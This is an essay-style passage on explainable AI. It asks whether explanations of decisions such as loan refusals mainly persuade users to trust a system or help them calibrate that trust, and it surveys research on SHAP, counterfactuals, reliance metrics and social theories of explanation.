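# Whether explanations of AI decisions are a means of persuading users to trust the system

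## AI explanations, trust and reliance

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that makes the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) traces the need for it back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with a component that explained its advice. Research grew sharply after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched an XAI programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme's stated aim was to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis, 2025).

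Researchers disagree about what explanations of AI decisions do for users. On the persuasion view, explanations work mainly to win users' trust and acceptance, and users get the system's services in return. On the calibration view, explanations should serve understanding, and they help people judge when a system deserves trust.

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to assess loan applications. A woman with an annual income of $28,000 applies, and the model rates her as too risky. The bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

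### Three explanations of one refusal

A bank that refuses an applicant a loan could show her a list of the features that most influenced the decision. It could instead offer a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to be different, such as "with $3,000 more income you would have got the loan." Or it could send her a fluent paragraph from a language model. All three are post-hoc explanations, produced by a second method after the decision, and are not the workings of the model itself. The bank is both the explainer and the provider, the organisation that decides what explanation to show. The applicant, who receives the explanation, is the explainee.

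The feature list usually comes from a method named SHAP. It gives each feature a signed number, which is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added to each possible combination of the others. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) gives such a list for a loan refusal: −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $28,000, −0.15 for existing debt of $10,000, and +0.10 for length of employment. The first three counted towards refusal and the last towards approval. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The two methods can produce different lists. On a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their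 ten most important features but did not reliably agree on the order.

A counterfactual explanation tells a loan applicant what change to their data would have altered the decision. A program varies the data and queries the model to find the smallest change that flips the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for such explanations with the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have received the loan at £45,000. The program needs only the model's outputs, so the bank can keep the model secret. But a decision usually has several counterfactuals. A higher income might have been enough, and so might a smaller loan or a longer time in the same job. The smallest change is not always the most useful one to know about, since some facts about a person are hard or impossible to alter. Somebody at the bank therefore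 has to choose which counterfactual the applicant sees.

The fluent paragraph is the newest of the three and builds on the first. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The model makes its prediction, SHAP assigns a value to each feature, and a program picks out the features with the largest values (three, in this study). These go into a prompt with the loan applicant's data, typical values among accepted applicants, the predicted risk and the threshold for refusal. A language model then writes the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant reads that a repayment period of 48 months is "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour.

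Language models can put numerical explanations into words, which is useful because, as Pratama and Tseng observe, neither a loan officer nor an applicant reads a row of signed decimals. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models by having them explain 400 adverse decisions about credit, employment and education. The best model got the direction of a feature's influence right about 99% of the time, and the worst about 71%. The most common error was presenting a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. So an explanation can be plausible (people find it convincing) without being faithful (correctly reporting what led the system to its decision).

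Even a faithful explanation covers only the system's decision, and the applicant may have a broader question in mind. Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The model may use income as a stand-in for something else, so the $3,000 in the counterfactual describes how the model decides and may have little to do with whether she would repay.

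### The employee and the applicant

A bank employee might also read the explanation given to an applicant. In many banks an employee sees the model's output first and decides what to do with it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a paper on the roles people play around machine-learning systems, treats the applicant as the "decision-subject" and the lender's customer-facing staff as "operators". It also notes that these staff may only pass on a decision whose logic their seniors have already fixed. Staff in that position have no advice to weigh, so questions of reliance concern employees who can overrule the model.

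In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) use credit scoring to show that the person using an AI system and the person it assesses have different things to lose. The loan officer risks lending to someone who later defaults, while the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. The loan officer can override a bad recommendation on the spot. The applicant can complain, apply elsewhere or try to earn more, but according to *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025), the imbalance of power makes contesting a decision especially hard when the people making it have no incentive to stand up for those it affects.

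Experiments differ in whether participants make the decision or are subject to it, and this affects what their results can support. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants acted as the bank, accepting or rejecting loan requests with AI advice that was sometimes wrong and with different kinds of explanation or none. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants acted as applicants, submitting loan requests to an AI system and reading its reasons for approval or rejection. The first design can show whether explanations improve lending decisions, while the second is better suited to showing how applicants perceive a decision and its explanation. Applying findings from one design to the other requires further argument.

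### Trust, reliance and persuasion

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Jacovi and colleagues hold that there is no trust without risk, so an employee who has already worked out the right answer by hand does not depend on the model, whatever he or she thinks of it. They add that trust always concerns something in particular. For example, the employee may trust the model to predict defaults but not to treat men and women alike.

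Warranted trust rests on the system's actual ability to do what the user trusts it to do. Under a test offered by Jacovi and colleagues, a user's trust is warranted if it would fall when someone secretly made the model worse. Trust that came from an attractive screen design would not fall, so it is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Manufactured trust is trust that a provider creates through the way it presents a system, and not through evidence that the system deserves it.

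Calibrated trust is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Some authors use "warranted" and "calibrated" almost interchangeably, but "warranted" concerns where trust comes from, while "calibrated" concerns how well its level matches the system's reliability. Trust can therefore be calibrated without being warranted. A bank employee who trusts a good model because of its logo has the right amount of trust for the wrong reason, and would probably trust a worse model just as much if it had the same logo. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws much the same distinction when it allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

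Reliance is whether a user follows the system's advice. Many studies have treated it and trust as the same thing. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish the two because trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. An employee who is short of time may follow a model they distrust, while another may trust the model but overrule it out of confidence in their own judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Assessing that requires checking case by case for over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

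Psychologists and political scientists use the word "persuasion" more neutrally than people do in everyday speech, where it often suggests trickery. A definition that included trickery would prejudge the dispute. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes persuasion as communication that intentionally aims to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, without coercion. By this definition, a doctor who uses accurate figures to talk a patient into a vaccination has persuaded the patient. Whether an act of persuasion is also manipulation is a separate question.

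On this definition, almost any successful explanation persuades to some degree, because the person receiving it comes to believe something new. That is not enough to establish the persuasion view, which makes the stronger claim that the main thing explanations do is win trust and acceptance.

### Measuring reliance

A little arithmetic helps to tell an explanation that merely wins agreement from one that improves judgement. Suppose the employee has two options, grant or refuse, and the model recommends one of them. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. Let r1 be the rate at which employees follow the model when it is right, and r0 the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong. The final decision is correct in two situations: the model is right and the employee follows it, or the model is wrong and the employee overrules it. The accuracy of the final decisions is therefore

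accuracy = p × r1 + (1 − p) × (1 − r0).

Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases, and employees follow it 70% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. Their accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66. The table compares this starting point with two imaginary explanations, first for this model and then for one that is right in only 40% of cases. All the figures are invented for illustration.

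| | r1 | r0 | Accuracy if p = 0.8 | Accuracy if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Explanation that adds 0.10 to both rates | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Explanation that raises r1 and lowers r0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

With the better model, both explanations raise accuracy, so both would look successful in a study that reported only accuracy. But the first explanation does not help employees tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones, since the gap between r1 and r0 stays at 0.20. It only makes them agree with the model more often, which raises accuracy because the model is usually right. In general, adding the same amount d to both rates changes accuracy by d × (2p − 1), which is positive when the model is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less than half the time. The same explanation therefore lowers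 accuracy from 0.58 to 0.56 with the poor model. The other explanation doubles the gap to 0.40 and raises accuracy with either model.

Schoeffer and colleagues leave models that are wrong more often than right out of their analysis. But a model's accuracy can differ between groups of cases. A model that does well overall might do badly on self-employed applicants, for example, and those are the cases in which the bank most needs an employee who will overrule it.

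The gain from blind agreement is also less impressive because an employee who always followed the good model would reach an accuracy of 0.80, more than any figure in the table. Keeping a human in the process improves accuracy only if the employee corrects more errors than they introduce. For example, with r1 at 0.95 and r0 at 0.50, accuracy would be 0.86.

How often people agree with a model overall and how accurate their final decisions are can each mislead when taken alone. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and two hypothetical explanations, each of which raises the accuracy of final decisions from 50% to 60%. With the first, people follow the model in only 30% of cases and never when it is wrong, while with the second they follow it in 90% of cases, including every case where it is wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*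 (2026) likewise recommends that researchers report responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately.

The measure treats the two kinds of wrong decision as equally bad, although a default and a lost customer cost a bank different amounts. It also requires knowing which recommendations were right. This is easy in an experiment with old data but hard in a working bank, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay. The measure also suits employees better than applicants, who do not choose whether to follow or overrule the recommendation. The nearest equivalent for applicants would be to compare how often they accept correct refusals with how often they accept mistaken ones.

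### Three forms of the question

Whether explanations are a means of persuading users to trust a system is really three questions, and they call for different evidence.

Researchers give mixed accounts of whether explanations of AI decisions are meant to build trust. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, starting with acceptance and adoption of the system and including revealing faulty reasoning and improving the model. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explanations: helping the person affected understand the decision, contest it and learn what to change. Their list leaves out trust, but they also write that building trust "is essential to increase societal acceptance" of such decisions. Jacovi and colleagues report that papers on explainable AI commonly claim to increase users' trust, and propose that the aim should instead be warranted trust in a system that deserves it and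 warranted distrust in one that does not.

Another question is whether explanations produce trust, whatever their designers intended. Only experiments can settle this, and they have to measure attitudes and behavior separately, because an explanation may improve employees' opinion of the model without changing how often they follow it, or the reverse.

The hardest question is whether the main function of explanations is to produce trust. Evidence that explanations sometimes win trust does not settle this, since under the calibration view they should also do so whenever the system is good. The persuasion view gains support if explanations mostly raise r1 and r0 together, and mostly lead applicants to accept refusals whether or not these are correct. The calibration view gains support if explanations mostly widen the gap between r1 and r0, and help applicants spot the refusals worth contesting.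 The two views are not exact opposites. The persuasion view describes what explanations do, while the calibration view is partly about what they should do, so it could still hold as a standard even if most of the explanations that banks now show their customers failed to meet it.

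## Explanation as a social act

Computer scientists have often treated an explanation as information about a model, which is good if it is accurate and readable. Philosophers and psychologists more often treat explaining as something one person does for another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 publications from these fields to show what XAI could learn. He complained that XAI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

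### Four findings about how people explain

Miller reports that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Speakers often leave the foil unsaid, yet the right answer depends on it. In one of his examples, a woman named Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have explained that too.

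When a refused loan applicant asks why, her question has several possible foils. She may want to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, why it refused her but approved her neighbour, or why it refuses her now when it lent to her two years ago. An income of $28,000 may explain why she was not approved. It does not explain why the bank approved a neighbour who earns the same, or why it lent to her two years ago if her income has not changed since. A counterfactual such as "with $3,000 more income you would have got the loan" addresses only the first of these questions.

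People also explain selectively. Any event has many causes, and they select only one or two, with some bias. Miller describes an experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants explained a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several. They tended to choose the single disease even when the figures they were given made the combination more likely, although the figures weakened this preference. A short explanation of a loan refusal may therefore convince people partly because it is short.

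The third finding is that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless they also hear what causes the pattern, although truth and likelihood still matter. A loan applicant who learns that many people with her profile default will probably ask why they do. This is a difficulty for explaining machine learning decisions, because a model can predict defaults from patterns without representing what causes them.

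Explanations are social because the explainer shapes them around what they think the listener already believes. Miller's evidence includes an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, who gave participants a police report about George, a young man charged with assault after a school fight. The report covered George and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who, they were told, knew about George, the circumstances, or neither. They tended to pick causes they thought the listener did not know.

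A bank employee explaining a refused loan could choose which reason to give based on what the applicant already believes. Suppose a credit score of 580 counted most against the applicant and her income came next. If she knows that her income is low but has never seen her credit score, the employee would do best to mention the score. If another applicant with identical data knows the score but believes the income is ample, the employee would do best to mention the income. Both explanations are true, and the model's calculation is the same for both applicants. A program that always reports the features with the largest SHAP values would give them the same explanation, because it has no information about what either of them believes.

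### The rules of conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose work Miller relies on for much of this, distinguishes finding a cause from explaining it. The explainer first works out why something happened and then presents the answer to somebody, to "resolve a puzzle in the explainee's mind". In these terms, SHAP does part of the first step, and someone else has to present the answer.

Hilton sees the presentation as a conversation, so he expects it to follow the rules, or maxims, that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative talk. The examples in the table apply them to the loan.

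| Maxim | What it asks of the speaker | How a bank might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | Blame the applicant's income when it hardly affected the decision |
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs and no more | List all 40 features in the model |
| Relation | Be relevant | Describe credit scoring in general to someone who asked about her own case |
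| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | Send a row of signed decimals |

Listeners also rely on these maxims and draw conclusions from what a speaker chose to mention. Miller describes an experiment in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some participants also received irrelevant facts about the student, and they made less extreme predictions for both study times. The experimenters inferred that these participants assumed the extra facts mattered. In a later study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts had been picked at random. A bank could therefore make the real reason for a refusal seem less important by adding true but irrelevant details.

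Bertram Malle, another psychologist, holds that people ask for explanations partly to find meaning and partly to manage their dealings with others, which includes changing other people's beliefs and impressions and influencing what they do. Malle and colleagues found that wording serves this second purpose. Someone explaining why a woman went back into her house can say "the key is still in the house" or "she thinks the key is still in the house." Both answers give the same reason, but the longer one suggests that the speaker may not agree with her. Similarly, a bank employee who explains a refusal by saying "your income is too low" endorses it, while one who says "the system rated your income as too low" keeps some distance from it. The applicant learns the same thing about the decision either way, but the wording may change what they think of the employee and the system.

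### Explaining as a speech act

Explaining could be either of two kinds of act that philosophers of language distinguish. An illocutionary act is what a speaker does in saying something, and a perlocutionary act is the effect on the hearer. Someone who shouts "the ice is thin" has warned a skater even if the skater carries on, but has frightened the skater only if the skater becomes afraid.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein treats explanation as an illocutionary act. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) quotes his definition, on which a person explains a matter by saying something with the intention of making the matter understandable, through the listener's knowledge that what was said is a correct answer to the question. The speaker must have this intention but need not succeed, and Achinstein stresses that a correct answer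 does not necessarily produce understanding. A bank that gives an applicant a correct reason for refusing her, and intends her to understand it, has explained the refusal even if she does not understand the letter.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) comes closer to a perlocutionary test. It treats explanation as a social process and therefore lets the explainee decide whether an explanation is sound or sufficient for understanding, a test the baffling letter fails.

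The choice between these definitions affects how an inspector would check the letters a bank sends to explain its decisions. Under the illocutionary definition, the inspector could assess the letters before any customer reads them, by checking whether they answer the question correctly. This is practical for a bank that sends thousands of letters, but the bank could pass with letters that few customers understand. Under the perlocutionary definition, only the customers can determine whether a letter explains the decision, and their answers will vary.

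Someone also has to decide which effect on the applicant counts. If it is understanding, she must do more than recall the letter. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that people who understand something can answer new questions about it. The applicant might have to say, for example, whether paying off half of her debt would have changed the decision. If the effect is satisfaction, a fluent letter that gives a wrong reason might do better than a correct one. Persuading is also a perlocutionary act, meaning one defined by its effect on the listener, since an applicant who remains unconvinced has not been persuaded. A researcher who only asks applicants whether they are satisfied therefore cannot tell whether the explanation made them understand the decision or merely accept it.

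Sovrano and Vitali tried to build Achinstein's idea into software. Because an intention to explain is hard to program, their software instead answers questions that users probably have but have not asked. More than 60 participants used a credit-approval system and a heart-disease predictor through one of three interfaces. The simplest displayed all the information at once. Another answered only "how" and "why" questions, and the most elaborate answered many other kinds and let users type their own. Answering more questions made the explanations significantly more effective and tended to increase satisfaction. But because the most elaborate interface both anticipated more questions and let users ask their own, it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed. The study measured usability, which does not show whether users trusted the right decisions.

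### Building understanding together

An explainee who asks a question still plays only a small part in the explanation. The linguist Katharina Rohlfing and her colleagues object that XAI treats explainees as passive because, even when a system adapts its explanation to a user's expertise or preferences, it does so in advance and the user then receives the result. Rohlfing is the spokesperson of TRR 318, a German research centre on explainability. In TRR 318's *Toward a More Social Approach to AI Research*, she says that XAI often leaves out social aspects because technology developers find them difficult to grasp.

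Her group's alternative is "co-construction", in which explainer and explainee build understanding together. *Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) summarises it as monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching the other person for signs of understanding or confusion. Scaffolding, a term from research on how adults teach children, means helping the learner do slightly more than they could manage alone, and withdrawing the help as they improve.

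Suppose the bank employee tells the applicant that her credit score was too low, and she looks puzzled. The employee notices and explains that the score reflects how reliably she has paid her bills. The applicant remembers disputing a phone bill last year, and now wants to know how to correct her credit record. Her question has changed during the conversation, and neither of them could have specified the new one beforehand. This is why Rohlfing and her colleagues think fitting an explanation to a user's profile is not enough.

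Transcripts of real explanations support this view. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from Supreme Court hearings, journalists' interviews, chatbot conversations and Reddit question sessions. The people receiving explanations asked follow-up questions and disputed what they heard, and the conversations moved from explanation into argument and back. The model of explanation dialogue built from these transcripts also closely matched 101 dialogues between 14 participants and a simulated AI agent.

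Developers have begun to build on the idea. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) presents a prototype that combines a language model with records of how a system reached its result, so that users and the prototype can work out an explanation together, step by step. In *Social Explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) set out three features of social interaction for such systems: it follows patterns, proceeds in increments and uses several channels, such as speech and gesture.

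None of this shows that co-construction leads people to trust the right systems. An explainer who monitors the other person learns what they have not understood, but also which objections they are likely to raise. Monitoring can therefore help a salesperson persuade a customer as well as help a tutor teach a pupil.

### Explanation without transparency

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that people who communicate have no access to each other's thoughts, and that each builds their own understanding from what the other says. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, applies this to AI. A colleague who explains a decision gives reasons afterwards, suited to whoever is asking, and nobody inspects the colleague's neurons. Esposito sees a double standard in accepting such explanations from people while requiring algorithms to reveal their inner workings. In her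 view, an AI explanation can be a "reformulation" that helps users make sense of a result and challenge it, while the system stays opaque.

Keenan and Sokol use Luhmann's division of communication into information, utterance and understanding. In the loan case, the information might be that the credit score counted against the applicant, the utterance is the sentence in her letter, and the understanding is what she makes of it. A full record of the model's calculations would be useless to her, so somebody has to select what to tell her. Keenan and Sokol conclude that a decision can be explained through a range of possible selections, none of which is the single true explanation.

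These accounts judge an explanation by a standard other than persuasion. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the other party understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. Keenan and Sokol similarly require only that the recipient can accept or reject the information with enough confidence. If an applicant understood a bank's reason for refusing her and then disputed it, the explanation would succeed on both accounts, but it would fail for a bank that wanted her to accept the refusal.

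The comparison with human colleagues has a weakness, however. Esposito expects that the information in an explanation will usually differ from what the machine used, but an applicant can contest a refusal effectively only if the reason she receives contributed to the decision. If the letter mentions her income but the model's output depended mainly on her postcode, correcting her income will achieve little.

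### Who is the explainer?

Hilton and Grice were writing about people, who have beliefs and can answer for what they say. Under Grice's maxim of quality, for example, speakers should say only what they believe. When software writes the letter to the loan applicant, it is less clear whose beliefs the letter would express.

The credit model calculates a risk but gives no reasons. SHAP and a language model supply the reasons, so they do much of what Hilton calls presentation. The designers decided how many features to mention and what instructions to give the language model. The bank adopted the design and sends the letter in its own name.

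Keenan and Sokol argue that an AI explainer only simulates communication. Its designers must anticipate how an exchange might continue, and neither the predictive model nor the explainer can "change its mind". By contrast, Rohlfing, Alpsancar and Schulte (2026), in *Responsibilities in sXAI* (social explainable AI), argue that as AI systems become more adaptive, people will come to consider them partners with their own roles in the dialogue.

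The claim that explainers cannot adapt looks dated now that a chatbot built on a language model can ask the applicant what she wants to know, detect her confusion and choose a different reason. In that sense, the chatbot acts as the explainer. But it works from the bank's instructions and data, and it cannot reverse the refusal unless the bank lets it. The bank decides what the explanation is for and can be held accountable for it. For questions about trust, it therefore makes most sense to treat the bank as the explainer, even though its staff may never see the chatbot's exact words.

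How much people trust an explanation can also depend on who appears to be giving it. Miller describes an experiment in which Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident that came from either a neutral bystander or the driver. Participants trusted the bystander more. They later remembered the account's false assumptions as facts if it came from the bystander, but not if it came from the driver. The experiment did not involve AI, but a loan applicant might likewise be less guarded if she thinks an explanation comes from an impartial machine and not from the bank that turned her down.

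### Does a fixed screen count as a conversation?

Many AI explanations are charts or paragraphs that the user cannot question. Miller argues that the conversational model still applies to visual explanations, because the questions and answers it describes need not be in words. A user can ask a question by clicking on part of a chart, and the program can respond with a picture. The model applies less well to a screen with nothing to click on.

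*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that researchers still mostly study explanations as static objects, which leaves out timing, tone and follow-up questions. In one of its scenarios, Margaret, who is 72, uses an app that tracks her medication and symptoms. The app suggests that she discuss something with her doctor. When she asks what was worrying, it gives her average blood pressure and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. The figures are accurate but confuse her, and she never mentions the matter to her doctor.

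A fixed explanation is perhaps best understood as a single turn in a conversation. Readers still assume that whatever it mentions is relevant, so Grice's maxims apply. But a bank that gives an applicant a fixed explanation has to guess what she already knows and which alternative outcome she is comparing the decision with (her foil). It cannot correct a wrong guess, monitor her understanding or scaffold it, because these require an exchange.

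Conversational explanations can be hard to verify, though. In another scenario from Mathur and Desai, a travel assistant recommends a destination and explains that it chose family-friendly parks because the user had mentioned travelling with a child. The explanation sounds attentive, but the user cannot tell whether the child affected the recommendation or the assistant came up with the reason afterwards.

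### Selecting for a purpose

On all these accounts, somebody chooses what to say and may do so for different purposes. Suppose that the applicant's income and postcode both contributed to the refusal. The bank might mention only her income because she has a chance of changing it, or because mentioning the postcode would invite a complaint. The letter would be the same in either case, and nothing in it would be false. Any explanation can therefore involve persuasion, and Miller notes that an explainer may want trust while the explainee wants understanding.

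But selecting causes does not by itself show that an explainer is trying to persuade. The participants who explained George's assault chose causes to suit what the listener knew, and had no obvious interest in persuading the listener. Madumal and colleagues distinguish persuasion dialogues, which start from conflicting opinions and aim to resolve them, from explanation dialogues, which start from a difference in knowledge and aim to remove it.

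Whether a statement explains or argues depends on what the listener already believes. Miller takes an example from the psychologists Antaki and Leudar: "The water is hot because the central heating is on." This is an explanation to someone who knows that the water is hot, but an argument that it must be hot to someone who doubts it. Similarly, a bank that tells a refused loan applicant "you are a high risk because your credit score is 580" is explaining only if she already accepts that she is a high risk. Many refused applicants probably do not, so the bank's letter will often work as an argument, whether or not anyone at the bank intended one.

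Even when an explainer is arguing for a decision, the argument can be sound, and the applicant may be right to accept it. Explainers do select and argue, which is therefore compatible with the view that explanations are a means of persuasion but does not establish it.

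## The case that explanations are persuasion

People who choose causes to suit a listener may have no interest in persuading anyone. The provider of an AI service usually has one, because a system that nobody uses earns nothing. The persuasion view builds on that interest, and its argument runs as follows:

1. A service built on an AI system needs users who trust the system.
2. The provider chooses what to explain and how to present it.
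3. The provider selects an explanation for its effect on the user.
4. So the working function of an explanation is to win trust, and in return for that trust the user receives the service.

None of the authors discussed below makes the whole argument, so this version combines points from several. Christoph Molnar comes closest in *Importance of Interpretability*, part of his online machine learning textbook, where he writes that machines have to "persuade" us to achieve their intended goal. His example is his robot vacuum cleaner, which got stuck on a bathroom carpet and reported that it needed an even surface. Molnar supposes that the full explanation might have included a low battery, a faulty wheel and a software bug, but the short message was enough for him to trust the robot. Like Miller, he notes that the explainer may want trust while the recipient wants understanding.

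In Molnar's vacuum cleaner example, the owner gets a partial explanation, trusts the robot and keeps using it to clean his floors. But Molnar doesn't claim that explanations exist mainly to keep people trusting and using a system. He also values them for scientific learning, finding errors and detecting discrimination.

### Whether a service needs trust

Researchers often blame distrust when people leave AI systems unused. Miller traces the revival of explainable AI to evidence that ethical concerns and users' lack of trust had limited the take-up of many applications. Models also predict students' performance well, but few classrooms use them. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) attributes this to a lack of explanations and a resulting lack of trust among students, parents and teachers.

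Liu, Su and Lease (2025), in *Rhetorical XAI*, describe a sales tool that only 10% of its intended users adopted, even though its predictions were 90% accurate. Experienced salespeople ignored it because it did not fit their professional intuition, while inexperienced ones trusted it too much.

Distrust can clearly keep people from using a system, but that doesn't mean every service must explain its decisions to win trust. Post offices use software to read addresses on envelopes, and Molnar points out that years of experience have shown that it works, so nobody needs an explanation of each reading. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, similarly observes that people use AI mostly for mundane, low-stakes tasks, where an unexplained or even incorrect model can be useful. Someone who accepts a suggested search term can see at once whether it is right.

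The premise is therefore most plausible where mistakes are serious and users cannot easily check the output, as with medical advice and credit decisions.

### Who chooses the explanation

A provider can choose from many explanations, which may conflict. Swamy applied five explanation methods to the same models and the same students, and found that they gave systematically different explanations of the predictions. A bank with five such methods could pick the one whose explanations its customers found most acceptable.

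Sarkar argues that no choice of this kind is neutral. In his view, people give every explanation with an outcome in mind, and users wrongly expect explanations from machines to be different. He considers a SHAP value objective only in the weak sense that a formula produces the same value for every reader, much as a person's explanation contains the same words for every listener. Somebody has to choose the formula, and he considers that choice political. For example, a bank that sends a refused applicant SHAP values directs her attention to her credit score of 580, while one that sends a counterfactual directs it to the $3,000 of income she lacks.

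His account of how explanations compress a model strengthens the point. Too much information overwhelms users, so a useful explanation can only be so long. Models can keep growing, and as they do, an explanation of the same length has to leave out more. The provider then has more to choose from, and the user sees a smaller share of it.

The provider can also influence users through presentation. Zieglmeier and Lehene (2022), in *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces*, built one version of an interface to encourage trust and another to reduce it. A preliminary test suggested that the trust-building measures could work. A provider could use such measures whether or not its system deserved trust.

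Providers do not have complete control, because the law limits what they can leave out and a chatbot lets users ask questions that its designers did not foresee. Sarkar's claim is also weaker than the persuasion view, since the intended outcome need not be trust. A teacher's explanation of long division is not neutral in his sense either, but the teacher wants the pupils to be able to divide.

### Selecting an explanation for its effect

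Miller comes close to the persuasion view when he remarks that, if the explainer's goal is to generate trust, persuading someone that a decision was correct could matter more than conveying its true cause. He adds that a less likely explanation might even be preferable if it is more convincing and gets the person to act in a beneficial way. Suppose a credit model refused an applicant because of an unusual combination of a dozen features, in which her income played a small part. "Your income is too low" would be easier to believe than the truth. However, Miller is describing a possibility, and most of his paper is about helping people understand.

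Symptom checkers are apps, usually chatbots, that ask about a person's symptoms, suggest a cause and advise how urgently to seek care (triage). In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2022) state that the apps' explanations are meant to generate enough trust that people follow the triage advice, which reduces the burden on the health system. The users, however, want to find out what is causing their symptoms. Two of the four authors knew the industry from having worked for Babylon Health, a company that developed a symptom checker. They held share options in the company, but it had no part in the study.

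Woodcock and colleagues examined ten commercial symptom checkers, and none let users indicate what kind of explanation they needed. The builders had chosen the explanation's form in advance, typically a single sentence. Some apps named one or two symptoms that had counted most towards the diagnosis. Others stated how many people with the same symptoms had received that diagnosis. Marketing specialists call this second kind "social proof", because people take cues from what others have done or experienced.

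The researchers then tested whether the type of explanation affects trust. They showed 750 people in the UK a video, about three minutes long, of a chatbot consultation that ended in one of two diagnoses: migraine, which most people know, or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. Each participant saw one of four endings:

| Type | What the chatbot gave as its reason for temporal arteritis |
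|---|---|
| Input influence | Severe pain at the temples and a painful scalp and jaw |
| Social proof | 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis |
| Counterfactual | Without the scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine |
| No explanation | Nothing |

Participants answered twelve questions about their faith in the system, willingness to rely on it, satisfaction and comprehension. The type of explanation made no significant difference to their answers for either migraine (P = .65) or temporal arteritis (P = .09). The disease mattered more, with answers differing significantly between the two diagnoses for three of the four endings, including the one with no explanation.

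Woodcock and colleagues suggest that participants judged the migraine diagnosis by what they already knew about migraine, and so had little need for the chatbot's explanation. With temporal arteritis, they may have wondered whether the chatbot had considered other diseases. Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared that it might have missed something more serious, and none of the explanations addressed that fear.

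The study has limits as a test of persuasion. The participants were healthy and watched someone else's consultation. Even those given no reason had seen the whole conversation and a description of the disease, which may have served as an explanation. With eight groups of about 94 people each, the study could also have missed small effects.

Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can be chosen for its effect and fail to produce it. In earlier interviews, people took smaller numbers of past cases as a sign of a less advanced AI, so the researchers used a large number, 8,217. Social proof still had no clear advantage. The persuasion view therefore needs separate evidence about what providers intend and what their explanations achieve.

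The study also complicates the claim that a service needs trust. Although trust in the explanations was middling, 91.5% of participants said they would consider using such a symptom checker. Fewer agreed that the patient in the video should follow its advice: 57.5% for migraine and 71.2% for temporal arteritis. A company that only needs people to open its app can manage with less trust than a health service that needs them to follow the advice.

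### Arguing that a system merits use

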